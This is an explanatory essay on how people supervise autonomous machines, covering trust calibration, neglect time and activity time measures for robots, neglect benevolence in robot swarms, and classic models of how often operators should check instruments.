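# Neglect Time, Trust and Monitoring in the Supervision of Autonomous Systems

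## What someone supervising an autonomous system has to decide

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it act and intervenes when needed, without controlling it continuously. A ship's officer does this while the autopilot steers, as does an operator in a power station's control room. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Here, a computer does the work of the staff.

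*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a more exact definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer senses what is happening, acts, and corrects itself based on the result, while people set its starting conditions and adjust it now and then. A looser sense also covers a computer that only translates an operator's command into detailed actions, with no feedback of its own. The strict sense is the one that matters for deciding how long to leave a machine alone, because a machine that cannot respond to new information soon needs a person to step in.

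Waymo's robotaxis, a current example, drive themselves, but the company employs remote assistants who give the cars advice and support. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said that these assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle"; only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, so if the assistants divided their time evenly, each car would get less than a minute and a half of human attention an hour.

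Supervisors would not divide their attention evenly among the cars, because a car that is driving well needs no help and some of the fleet is presumably parked at any moment. Outsiders cannot work out how much attention the cars actually take. Senator Markey said that none of the seven companies that answered his inquiry, including Waymo, had disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported.

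Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other at very short intervals, while the lessons that improve planning take much longer to arrive. Supervisors plan and instruct for a reason known in advance and intervene because something has happened, but most of the attention they give to monitoring goes to a machine that turns out to be working properly.

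A supervisor's attention is scarce, and better displays can ease the shortage but not remove it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because the machine acts partly on its own and the whole system is complex, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and may not be able to take in all the relevant facts even with access to them. One supervisor may also serve many machines. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes this supervisor as "on the loop", meaning that the person gets status updates and offers guidance while the machine takes its own actions. A supervisor on the loop has to decide when to look, whereas a person "in the loop" must approve each action before the machine takes it, and so knows to look when the machine is waiting.

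### Trust and reliance

Trust partly guides that choice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary much later research has adopted, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who knows for certain what a machine will do, or who has nothing to lose, has no need to trust it. Reliance, by contrast, is what the person does with the machine, such as leaving it running.

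Lee and See's review places trust and reliance in a sequence that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein had proposed for behaviour generally. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so intentions and circumstances also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Not all researchers defined trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and other researchers defined it as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload or of operators' confidence in their own skill.

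The objection matters in practice because the two do not always match. An operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports from earlier research that people under a very high workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. A supervisor with forty machines may look at each one only once an hour and still be deeply uneasy about all of them.

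This also makes trust hard to study. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, note that nobody can measure trust directly and that researchers often measure reliance instead, at the risk of capturing only reliance. In their experiment, 80 people searched an on-screen grid alongside a software agent and rated their trust in it from 1 to 9 after each round. A rating is closer to the attitude itself than a log of behaviour is, but it depends on people reporting their trust accurately. Frequent checks in a supervisor's log are therefore weak evidence of distrust, since the supervisor may just have had time to spare.

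Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust (other authors say undertrust) falls short of them. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

They add two finer distinctions, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well a person's trust separates good machines from poor ones. A supervisor who trusts a robot that fails every shift about as much as one that fails twice a year has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular functions. For example, someone might trust a robot to find its way round a building but not trust its gauge readings.

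Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whether or not that impression is accurate, so a good machine does not guarantee calibrated trust. The sources disagree about how much people trust a system at first. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, and thought this usually appropriate, but admitted that the evidence conflicted. In one study, relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. Hobbs and colleagues, writing almost four decades later, summarise research in which people begin by assuming that automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly at the first error. If that is the usual pattern, a supervisor could go from overtrust to distrust without any change in the machine.

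### Looking too seldom and looking too often

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. The link between attitude and behaviour is loose, for the reasons already given, and an overloaded operator can misuse a machine without overtrusting it.

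Both terms fit most easily where a person either switches the automation on or leaves it off. Lee and See treat reliance that way for simplicity but concede that in practice it is often a matter of degree. For a supervisor it nearly always is, because the machine is already running and the supervisor has to decide how long to leave it before the next look. Looking too soon and looking too late are both errors, and they have different consequences.

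A supervisor who checks a system too rarely may not notice a failure until it has caused damage. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to handle that change and stopped correcting for wind and current. More than a day later the ship ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. No one was hurt or killed, but damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US accident investigators to the cruise line, listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and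 the second officer's failure to act on several warnings.

The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly when he expected one but did not confirm which buoy it was. His successor on watch never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. When lookouts then reported lights that should not have been there, he did nothing. Setting the radar to a range of 12 miles instead of 6 would have shown him Nantucket Island, and he could have consulted a second positioning system that he knew to be accurate in those waters. Looking at the central console more often would not have helped, because it displayed the same wrong position each time. A check that cannot reveal the failure takes up attention without improving safety.

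A supervisor who checks a system too often has less time for other work. This loss is easier to miss because accident investigators don't measure it. Sheridan and Hennessy describe an operator who distrusts a system that deserves trust and spends much additional time checking its low-level functions. They suggest that past some point the operator will prefer to do the job by hand and will be more efficient that way. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers altogether, which undermined their benefit. Excessive checking is a milder form of this problem because the machine still does its task but frees little of the supervisor's time.

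Checking a robot more often catches failures sooner but takes more of the supervisor's day. Calibrated trust alone doesn't determine the right interval, which also depends on the consequences of a failure. If a failure means a missed reading for one supervisor and a flood for another, they can have the same accurate view of the robot and still be right to check it at different intervals.

### Why more autonomy does not settle it

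A more reliable machine fails less often, so each check is less likely to find anything and the supervisor can wait longer between checks. But as long as the machine can fail and checking takes time, the supervisor can still check too rarely or too often. Keeping the old routine after an upgrade means checking too much, while stopping checks altogether only delays an unnoticed failure.

A system's reliability also affects the person supervising it. *Making Automation Work* describes an "automation paradox", in which operators are more likely to stop paying attention as a system becomes more reliable, while growing complexity can make accidents rarer but the remaining failures more severe. The article quotes John D. Lee, co-author of the 2004 review, as saying that better automation makes catastrophic failures harder to guard against. It presents this as a general observation, not a measured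 result, so experiments are needed to determine how strong the effect is.

When autonomy frees operators' attention, organisations often use it to run more machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe this in spaceflight, where each spacecraft traditionally had its own control room of operators. There are now too many objects in space to staff a room for each, which is one reason for adopting autonomy, since it lets a few operators manage many craft. Operators therefore have no more attention to spare than before, even though each spacecraft needs less of it.

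### An inspection robot

An invented case, simple enough to calculate with, shows what the decision looks like in numbers. A robot patrols an industrial plant and reads the gauges. One supervisor is responsible for it and has other work to do. The assumptions are these:

- The robot fails on average once in 800 minutes, and is as likely to fail in one minute as in any other.
- A failed robot stays failed until the supervisor looks.
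- A look takes one minute and reveals any failure.
- Each minute of unnoticed failure costs as much as four minutes of the supervisor's time.

The last assumption makes it possible to measure both errors in minutes of the supervisor's own work. If the robot has been stuck for ten minutes when the supervisor finds it, the delay is as bad as losing forty minutes of that work. A check that finds the robot working properly wastes one minute. Repair time doesn't affect the comparison, because the supervisor has to spend it no matter when they discover the failure.

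A supervisor who watches the robot constantly catches every failure at once but gets nothing else done. One who never looks loses no time until the first failure, then loses four minutes for every minute that passes. The best checking interval lies between these extremes and has to be calculated. Trust affects the first assumption in that calculation, which is how often the robot fails. A supervisor who believes that it fails once in 8,000 minutes overtrusts it, and one who believes that it fails once in 80 distrusts it. Either could do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong interval.

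Real supervisors rarely have such numbers. They would first have to measure the machine's neglect time, which is how long it performs acceptably without attention. Checking the machine also doesn't always reveal a failure, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* found out. And the cost of a failure may not rise steadily with time. The ship's drift cost almost nothing in open water, but about $7 million when it reached the shoal.

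## Measuring how long a machine can be left alone

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so anyone who wants to measure it has to settle that first. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out a procedure that later robot studies built on:

1. Choose a measure of how well the robot is doing at any given moment. For a robot driving to a target, this could be the speed at which it closes the distance.
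2. Plot that measure against the time since a person last attended to the robot. The result is the neglect curve, which normally slopes downwards.
3. Set the lowest performance that is acceptable for the job.
4. Find the point where the curve drops below that minimum. The time at that point is the neglect time.

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot. It accepts a compass direction and a distance, drives that way, and stops when it has covered the distance or met an obstacle. On any single leg, it travels at full speed and then stops, so its performance curve is a step. The curve slopes only when averaged over many legs, because the robot meets an obstacle sooner on some than on others.

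Halfway down the slope, therefore, half of the runs may have ended while the rest are going well, so the robot isn't necessarily working at half speed. The invented inspection robot also behaves this way, since it is either reading gauges or stuck. For such a machine, the minimum in step 3 sets the largest chance the supervisor will accept of finding it stopped.

The measure in step 1 can also mislead. A robot may appear to perform excellently at a given moment because it is closing quickly on its target, while it is driving into a dead end that it will have to back out of. Its progress on the whole task is then negative. The autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* would have scored well on how closely it held its planned track, but only because its position data were wrong.

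### What moves the curve

Harder tasks shorten neglect time. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, difficulty depends on how densely trees and rocks cover the ground. A much larger world with more obstacles but the same density produces the same curve, because the robot still travels about as far before it hits something. Sensor errors, moving obstacles and rough ground can also make a task harder.

The effect also differs between machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) had people direct simulated robots through mazes. When obstacles filled 22% of the maze instead of 35%, the average time a robot kept going after a command rose by 14% for a robot that stopped at every obstacle, but by 68% for one that could plan a way round them. A neglect time measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to neglect time in another, and no standard correction would suit every machine.

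Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. The robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it does no extra work on the way. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of a robot that bounced off obstacles. At the lowest setting, it kept going 3.4 times as long after each command as at the highest, which was nominally five times as fast. If the settings were proportional to real speed, the robot covered only about two thirds as much ground per command at the lowest setting.

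As an exception, Olsen and Goodrich point out that going slower might be a good idea if the robot's job were to study the rocks and trees along the way. An inspection robot that reads gauges more accurately at low speed would be another. But someone comparing two robots needs to know both how much work each one does and how long it can be left alone.

A better way to lengthen neglect time is to let the robot handle more problems itself, for example by giving it enough vision to steer around a tree. Olsen and Goodrich note that engineers had already done much of this work for robots with slow communication links. Such a robot has to cope while it waits for instructions, much as it would while its user attends to something else.

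### Testing the robot alone or recording it in use

There are two ways to collect the times. One is to test the robot by itself, starting it in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it makes acceptable progress. The average over many trials depends only on the robot and the task. The other is to record people using the robot and measure the time from each instruction until performance drops below the minimum or the user gives a new instruction. Olsen and Goodrich thought the second method was more accurate, but its result also depends on the user, since someone who doesn't trust the robot will step in much sooner.

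Olsen and Wood began by testing robots alone. They wanted to predict fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively, and the times they obtained didn't fit their equation. When they watched videotapes of people at work, they found that the test had consistently overestimated neglect time, for three reasons:

- **Users foresaw trouble.** A robot could have run on until it reached a dead end of trees and rocks, but users regularly saw this coming and redirected it early.
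- **Users gave short goals.** They often didn't trust the robot to work out small problems, so they sent it only as far as they believed it could get.
- **Users watched the robot while it ran.** The test could not show how much of the robot's running time overlapped with the time its user spent on it.

Only the short goals clearly reflect a lack of trust. A user who steers a robot away from a dead end may be right to do so. If so, the test overstated the robot's performance by counting driving into the dead end as progress. A gap between a robot's test results and its record in use therefore does not by itself show that people supervise it too closely.

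The gap may well be larger with real robots. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust their simulated robots, which never crashed or broke down, more than real ones. Users who trusted a robot less would step in sooner, so the recorded times would be shorter.

### Activity time

Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with something easier to record. Activity time runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, whether or not anyone is watching. They relate the two as follows:

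AT = O × IT + NT

Activity time (AT) is the time the robot spends working, and interaction time (IT) is the time a person spends on the robot in each episode. O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also working, so O × IT is the time when the robot is working and has the person's attention. Neglect time (NT) is the rest of the activity time, or AT − O × IT.

Cars and factory robots are at opposite extremes. A car is nearly always moving while the driver steers, so O is about 1. The driver can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero. Activity time is therefore about equal to interaction time, and a person can drive only one car at once. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and all of its activity time is neglect time. After a day of setup, it may run for days or months.

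Activity time can overstate how free the supervisor is. If a robot runs for ten minutes after a command and its user watches it the whole time, its activity time is ten minutes but its neglect time is zero. Olsen and Wood give the example of a user who doesn't trust a robot's distance gauge and watches to make sure it stops in the right place. A log of commands and stops would look the same if the user had gone to do something else.

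To get neglect time from such a log, one would also need O and IT. These are hard to obtain because much of an interaction consists of noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do, none of which a computer can record directly. Olsen and Wood didn't need the separate values to compare interfaces, but someone planning a supervisor's day needs them.

Measuring activity time also requires a way to tell when a robot has stopped making progress. This was simple in Olsen and Wood's mazes, where a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. A more intelligent robot may move away from its goal for a while to avoid an obstacle, and an observer can't always tell such a detour from aimless wandering.

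### Separating the machine from its user

Observed neglect time thus depends on both what the machine can do and what its user believes it can do. A short time may mean that the robot performs poorly, that its user doubts a good robot, or that the user notices problems the robot can't detect. An improvement to the robot may be real even if the logged times don't change. Olsen and Goodrich observe that people ignore abilities they don't clearly understand and set the robot more conservative goals than it needs. The same uncertainty affects logs of how long AI software agents run before someone interrupts them.

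A partial remedy is to record how each run ended. If the robot stopped by itself, the log gives the time it lasted, but if the user stepped in while it was still working, the log gives only a minimum. The usual statistical methods for such data assume that the interruption had nothing to do with how close the robot was to failing. People often step in because they think it is about to fail, so these methods would tend to make the robot look better than it is.

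An experiment can do better by showing different people exactly the same machine behaviour. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did this with 27 staff and students from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by giving it a new point to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened, and any differences in timing had to come from the people.

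The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced participants, who tended to wait until the robot was nearer to the point where the designers had set it up to fail. Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored when left alone. Experienced and intermediate participants improved on the robot's own performance. The novices made no significant difference on average, and some made its performance worse.

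Running the simulation forward matters because timing alone can't show whether an early intervention was needless or prevented a failure. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had little trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake.

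The evidence that expertise changes timing is weaker than it looks, because only five participants were experienced. The statistical test also treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. Being allowed to intervene only once also gives people a reason to hold back that a real supervisor doesn't have. The design is sound, though, and an organisation with recordings of its own machines could use it to find out how much its supervisors differ.

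### Measuring neglect and recovery together

Researchers can also control when the user returns to the robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reports such a study, of 40 students who had never driven the robots before. Each student guided a simulated robot through a maze for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer kept them away for a randomly chosen time, so a nervous user couldn't return early. While away, they guided a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic.

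The performance measure was the rate at which the robot approached its goal along the shortest route, divided by its top speed. A score of 1 meant perfect progress, 0 meant none, and a negative score meant the robot was moving away. The software also used the robot's sensor readings to rate the difficulty of its surroundings from 0 to 1, based on the number of branches and the amount of clutter.

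Crandall and colleagues drew two curves from these data, the neglect curve and one they called interface efficiency, which showed how quickly performance recovered once the user came back. They needed both because a robot that runs for a long time unattended may still save its user very little if it takes a long time to set going again. They use "neglect tolerance" to mean neglect time and interaction time taken together, a broader sense than Olsen and Goodrich's.

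The students controlled the robots in one of three ways. They used a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next junction, or placed a series of markers on a map for it to follow. Crandall and Goodrich's *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, an earlier account of the experiment, explains that the computer had to cut joystick users off after ten seconds. Their robot's performance collapsed as soon as they left it, so they had little reason to leave.

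In surroundings of moderate difficulty (0.35 on the scale), a robot following markers still performed at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while a robot controlled by joystick or junction commands was at or near zero. The joystick brought a neglected robot to its peak within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the other methods. But to keep average performance at about 0.3, a joystick user had to give the robot almost constant attention, and a user of junction commands had to give it far more attention than a user of markers.

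The recovery curve also shows why neglect time can't simply be read off the neglect curve. When users return to a robot, they need a moment to work out where it is and what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime. If they wait until performance reaches the minimum, it may fall below that level before they can help. They have to return earlier, by an amount that depends on the interface.

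A machine's neglect time also depends on the minimum performance required. Raising the minimum improves average performance but forces the user to return sooner. Crandall and colleagues based their minimum on average performance, but they suggest that some jobs need a different kind of standard, such as being "90% confident that the robot won't fail". That would suit the inspection robot better, because an average may not distinguish between being stuck for part of a shift and working slightly less well throughout it.

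Crandall and colleagues repeated the study with a real robot in a condemned building, where boxes made the rooms more like a maze. Eight students with some experience of driving the robot played Tetris when they were not attending to it. Performance again declined less with markers than with junction commands, but junction commands now produced a higher peak. The real robot was less certain of its own position than the simulated one, so a marker on the map didn't always match the right place in the building. A supervisor who relied on the simulation alone would have overrated the markers.

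The computer decided how long the students stayed away, but the students could still affect the results through the instructions they left the robot. A cautious user who places two markers instead of ten, for example, will return to a robot that stopped long ago. Crandall and colleagues therefore advise measuring with people who have the same skills as the eventual users.

The method also takes a lot of testing. The simulated study needed 120 ten-minute sessions, or 20 hours, for three ways of controlling one type of robot. The master's thesis behind the work, *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003), reports that a few experiments are enough to approximate the curves, which would make the method more practical for organisations that often change their robots or software.

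### Robot swarms and the benefit of waiting

A robot swarm's neglect curve can rise before it falls, unlike the curves described so far. The many simple robots in a swarm coordinate by responding to their neighbours, with no central controller. After a command they need time to settle into the new behaviour, and a second command sent too soon disturbs them again, so it can be better to leave the swarm alone for a while before giving it new instructions. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) calls this neglect benevolence.

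In their experiment, 21 people each directed a simulated swarm of 40 robots to search a 100-by-100-metre field for 40 targets. When a user gave the swarm a direction, each robot received it with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. Robots that stayed within range of one another gradually aligned, but each new command introduced new errors. A scattered swarm was also less useful, because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once.

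Walker and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no communication delay. In the second, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm and information took ten seconds to come back. The third had the same delays, but the display also showed where each robot would probably be when a command took effect.

| Condition | Average commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Average targets found |
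|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity here is a mathematical measure of how well linked the robots are, and it falls to zero if the swarm splits. With the delay, users waited to see the effect of each command before giving another. The swarm held together better, but users found fewer targets. With the predictive display, they found nearly as many as users without a delay, and the difference was not statistically significant.

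Walker and colleagues regard this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. It is good evidence that waiting improved the state of the swarm, but not that waiting helped people find targets, since neither group with a delay found more of them. The delay also gave users out-of-date information as well as making them wait, so an experiment that changed only the waiting time would give a clearer answer.

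Mathematics gives the idea firmer support. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined it formally, proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command. The calculation is demanding. According to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), it requires working out how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each of various times. The survey suggests a rougher estimate, based on the time since the last command, how closely the robots keep to the intended direction, and how well they stay together.

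People can also learn the timing themselves. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked participants to change a swarm's shape and found that they learned to time their input close to the calculated optimum. Displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve the participants' performance.

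Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay commands, but a supervisor can still watch the swarm while it settles. Watching doesn't disturb the swarm and may show the supervisor when it is ready for the next command. Waiting while watching can also make sense with a single robot. One participant in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues waited 10 to 20 seconds before intervening when a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

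## Choosing how often to check

When a supervisor should look depends on the neglect curve, how much time and effort a look takes, and how much harm an unnoticed failure does. Most of the early research on this question studied people watching dials. It produced several models that differ on what should trigger a look: how fast a reading changes, the risk that builds up while nobody looks, or the age of the last reading. A later model also included how much an instrument stands out and how much effort it takes to look at it, which have little to do with whether a look is needed.

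### How fast the reading changes

In 1964 John Senders proposed that how often someone should look at an instrument depends on its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. He took the idea from the sampling theorem in communication engineering. If a signal contains nothing faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct it. With fewer readings, a fast swing can look the same as a slow one. A pointer whose fastest swing takes two seconds there and back has a bandwidth of 0.5 cycles per second, so it needs one look a second. A pointer that moves half as fast needs a look every two seconds.

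Senders tested this on five students, who watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day for 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. A camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at a dial with bandwidth W an average of 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, fairly close to the predicted 2W. The correlation between bandwidth and rate of looking was 0.98.

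The fit was worse when Senders, Elkind and colleagues used six dials, some of them much slower, in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966). They designed the task to take up all of a person's attention. The six bandwidths added up to 1.2 cycles per second, which required 2.4 looks a second. At 0.4 seconds a look, a person can manage at most 2.5. The results below are averages for the three high-school students whose recordings had no technical faults.

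| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Seconds between looks, in theory | Seconds between looks, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 4.5 |

The observed figures include a correction, because two looks in a row at the same dial appear the same on camera as one long look. The students looked at the fastest dial a little less often than the theory required and at the slowest almost four times as often. They had so little attention to spare that some of the extra looks at slow dials had to replace looks at fast ones. Overall, the rate of looking rose by 1.34W, compared with 2W in the theory.

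Senders and colleagues suspected that forgetting was part of the reason. Someone who last saw a dial 15 seconds ago is unsure where the pointer has moved since, and may also be unsure where it was. Looking again removes both doubts, so someone with imperfect memory has reason to look more often than the signal alone requires.

They also suspected their signals, which were built from sine waves and were partly predictable. The students found the task much harder with more random signals. The two students whose films they analysed looked away from the dials about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 5% before. This pair came closer to the theory but still looked at the slow dials too often.

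A more basic problem is that the sampling theorem gives the number of readings needed to reconstruct a signal, whereas the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this. Bandwidth predicted looking as well as it did because all the pointers ranged about equally widely and had the same limits. If a pointer rarely came near its limit, an observer could safely ignore it for long periods, however fast it moved.

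One of the technical faults created an accidental experiment when the fastest dial stopped working as the camera was filming a student. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She divided the time she saved roughly equally among the other five dials.

This is sensible if a still pointer means that nothing is happening. But a stuck robot also stops sending new readings, and a frozen gauge keeps showing the same one. A supervisor who checks only as often as the reading changes will gradually stop checking machines that have failed in this way. One student's behaviour can't show how common this is, but the problem follows from the rule itself, because a signal that never changes has a bandwidth of zero and so requires no checks.

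### Repeating the experiment

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second, compared with 12 frames a second in Senders's film. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of the dials and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed its limit.

The relation between bandwidth and looking was almost the same as before. The rate of looking rose by 0.61W in the first video and 0.68W in the last, compared with 0.61W in Senders's data without the correction for repeated looks. Eisma and colleagues compare these figures with the theoretical 2W, which makes people seem further from the theory than they were, because the new data also leave out repeated looks. Correcting for them had raised the figure in the 1966 data to 1.34W.

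Senders believed his theory applied only to people with long practice, writing "No novices need apply". Yet the new students, who had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, behaved much like his did after ten hours or more of practice. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people don't have to learn each dial's bandwidth, because they can respond to what the pointer is doing at the moment.

Their recordings supported this. Unlike Senders, the researchers knew where every pointer was each time a student looked. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. When a pointer on a slow dial moved fast, it drew about as much attention as one on a fast dial.

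The students must have seen something of a pointer's movement out of the corner of their eye, because they responded to it before looking at the pointer. This limits how far the results apply to supervising robots. A supervisor at a desk has no peripheral view of a robot in another building, so unless the robot raises an alarm, nothing about its state will prompt the supervisor to check it at the right moment.

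Looking at a dial also did not guarantee that the students noticed a crossing. They responded within half a second of only about half the crossings, and of only 31% of those on the slowest dial, although they looked at that dial more often than Senders's theory requires. This may be partly because it is hard to judge exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line.

### Risk and the age of the last reading

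In *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, Carbonell (1966) tried to explain how pilots of high-performance jets read their instrument panels. In his model, the instruments compete for the pilot's attention, and the urgency of looking at one is the risk of not looking at it. Eisma and colleagues explain that this risk depends on the probability that the reading will go past its limit, which grows with the time since the last look, and on how serious the consequences would be if it did. The pilot's best strategy is always to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Looking at an instrument resets its risk to zero, while the risks for the other instruments keep rising.

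The model deals with two weaknesses in Senders's rule. An instrument whose reading changes slowly can still need frequent checks if an error would be disastrous. A machine that sends no signal also becomes more urgent to check over time, because the chance that it has failed keeps growing. Carbonell and two colleagues tested the model experimentally in 1968, and the results supported it, but Eisma and colleagues say it has received little attention since.

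The last reading also affects how quickly the risk grows. In the 1966 report, Elkind worked this out for a signal that varies randomly around an average of zero. Suppose the observer has just seen a value Y and wants to know how long it is safe to look away. The observer should look again when

L = ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²)

Here L is the limit, σ is the signal's standard deviation (its typical distance from the average), and n depends on the chance of missing a crossing that the observer will accept. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the last reading is related to the present value. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the reading ages.

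The first term on the right is the best guess about the present value, which drifts back towards the average. The second is a margin for uncertainty, which widens as ρ falls. When their sum reaches the limit, the reading is too old to rely on. If the observer has just seen the signal at its limit, the permitted time away is zero.

For example, with a limit of two standard deviations, a safety margin of n = 3 and a correlation that decays exponentially with time, an observer who finds the pointer at its average can wait more than four times as long as one who finds it halfway to the limit. Senders's original rule would give both the same interval.

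Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, treated the question as one about payoffs. His supervisor resets a machine's controls after each look, using the best information available, and leaves them alone until the next look. The settings suit the process less well as that information ages. Sheridan gave a procedure for finding the wait between looks that maximises whatever the supervisor is trying to achieve.

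The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a statistical method for valuing information before obtaining it. For each reading that a look might produce, the supervisor works out the best response and how much better the outcome would be than without looking, then averages these gains, weighted by how likely each reading is. Looking is worthwhile when the average gain exceeds what the supervisor loses by looking. A look that couldn't change what the supervisor does next has no value by this test, however uncertain the supervisor is. Elkind's observer, by contrast, looks whenever the chance of a crossing gets too high, even if nothing can be done about it.

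### What else draws attention

These models mostly describe when a person ought to look. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003, tries to predict where people do look. It is named after four influences:

- **Salience** is how much something stands out from its surroundings.
- **Effort** is how far the eyes or head have to move to see it.
- **Expectancy** is how likely the person thinks it is that something will change there, much like Senders's bandwidth.
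- **Value** is how important it is to notice the change, or what it would cost to miss it.

Effort makes a look less likely, while salience, expectancy and value make it more likely. Expectancy and value are good reasons to look, and correspond roughly to the probability and cost terms in Carbonell's model. Salience is a good reason only if the designers have made urgent things stand out. Effort can justify fewer looks, but a machine is no less likely to fail because its screen is in an awkward place.

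Eisma and colleagues say that experiments have widely supported the model, and their own results suggest that effort matters. The students' rate of looking rose by 1.00W when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display, but by only 0.44W when those dials were in the corners. With the fastest dials in the corners, the students also looked at the slowest dial about twice as often (0.252 times a second instead of 0.128), apparently because it was now in the middle.

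The comparison isn't clean, though, because each arrangement appeared in only one video, and each video had its own pointer movements. The figure also didn't fall steadily as the arrangements became more awkward. It was 0.38W in the fifth of the seven and 0.66W in the sixth. The two extremes fit the theory, but something besides distance also affected the students.

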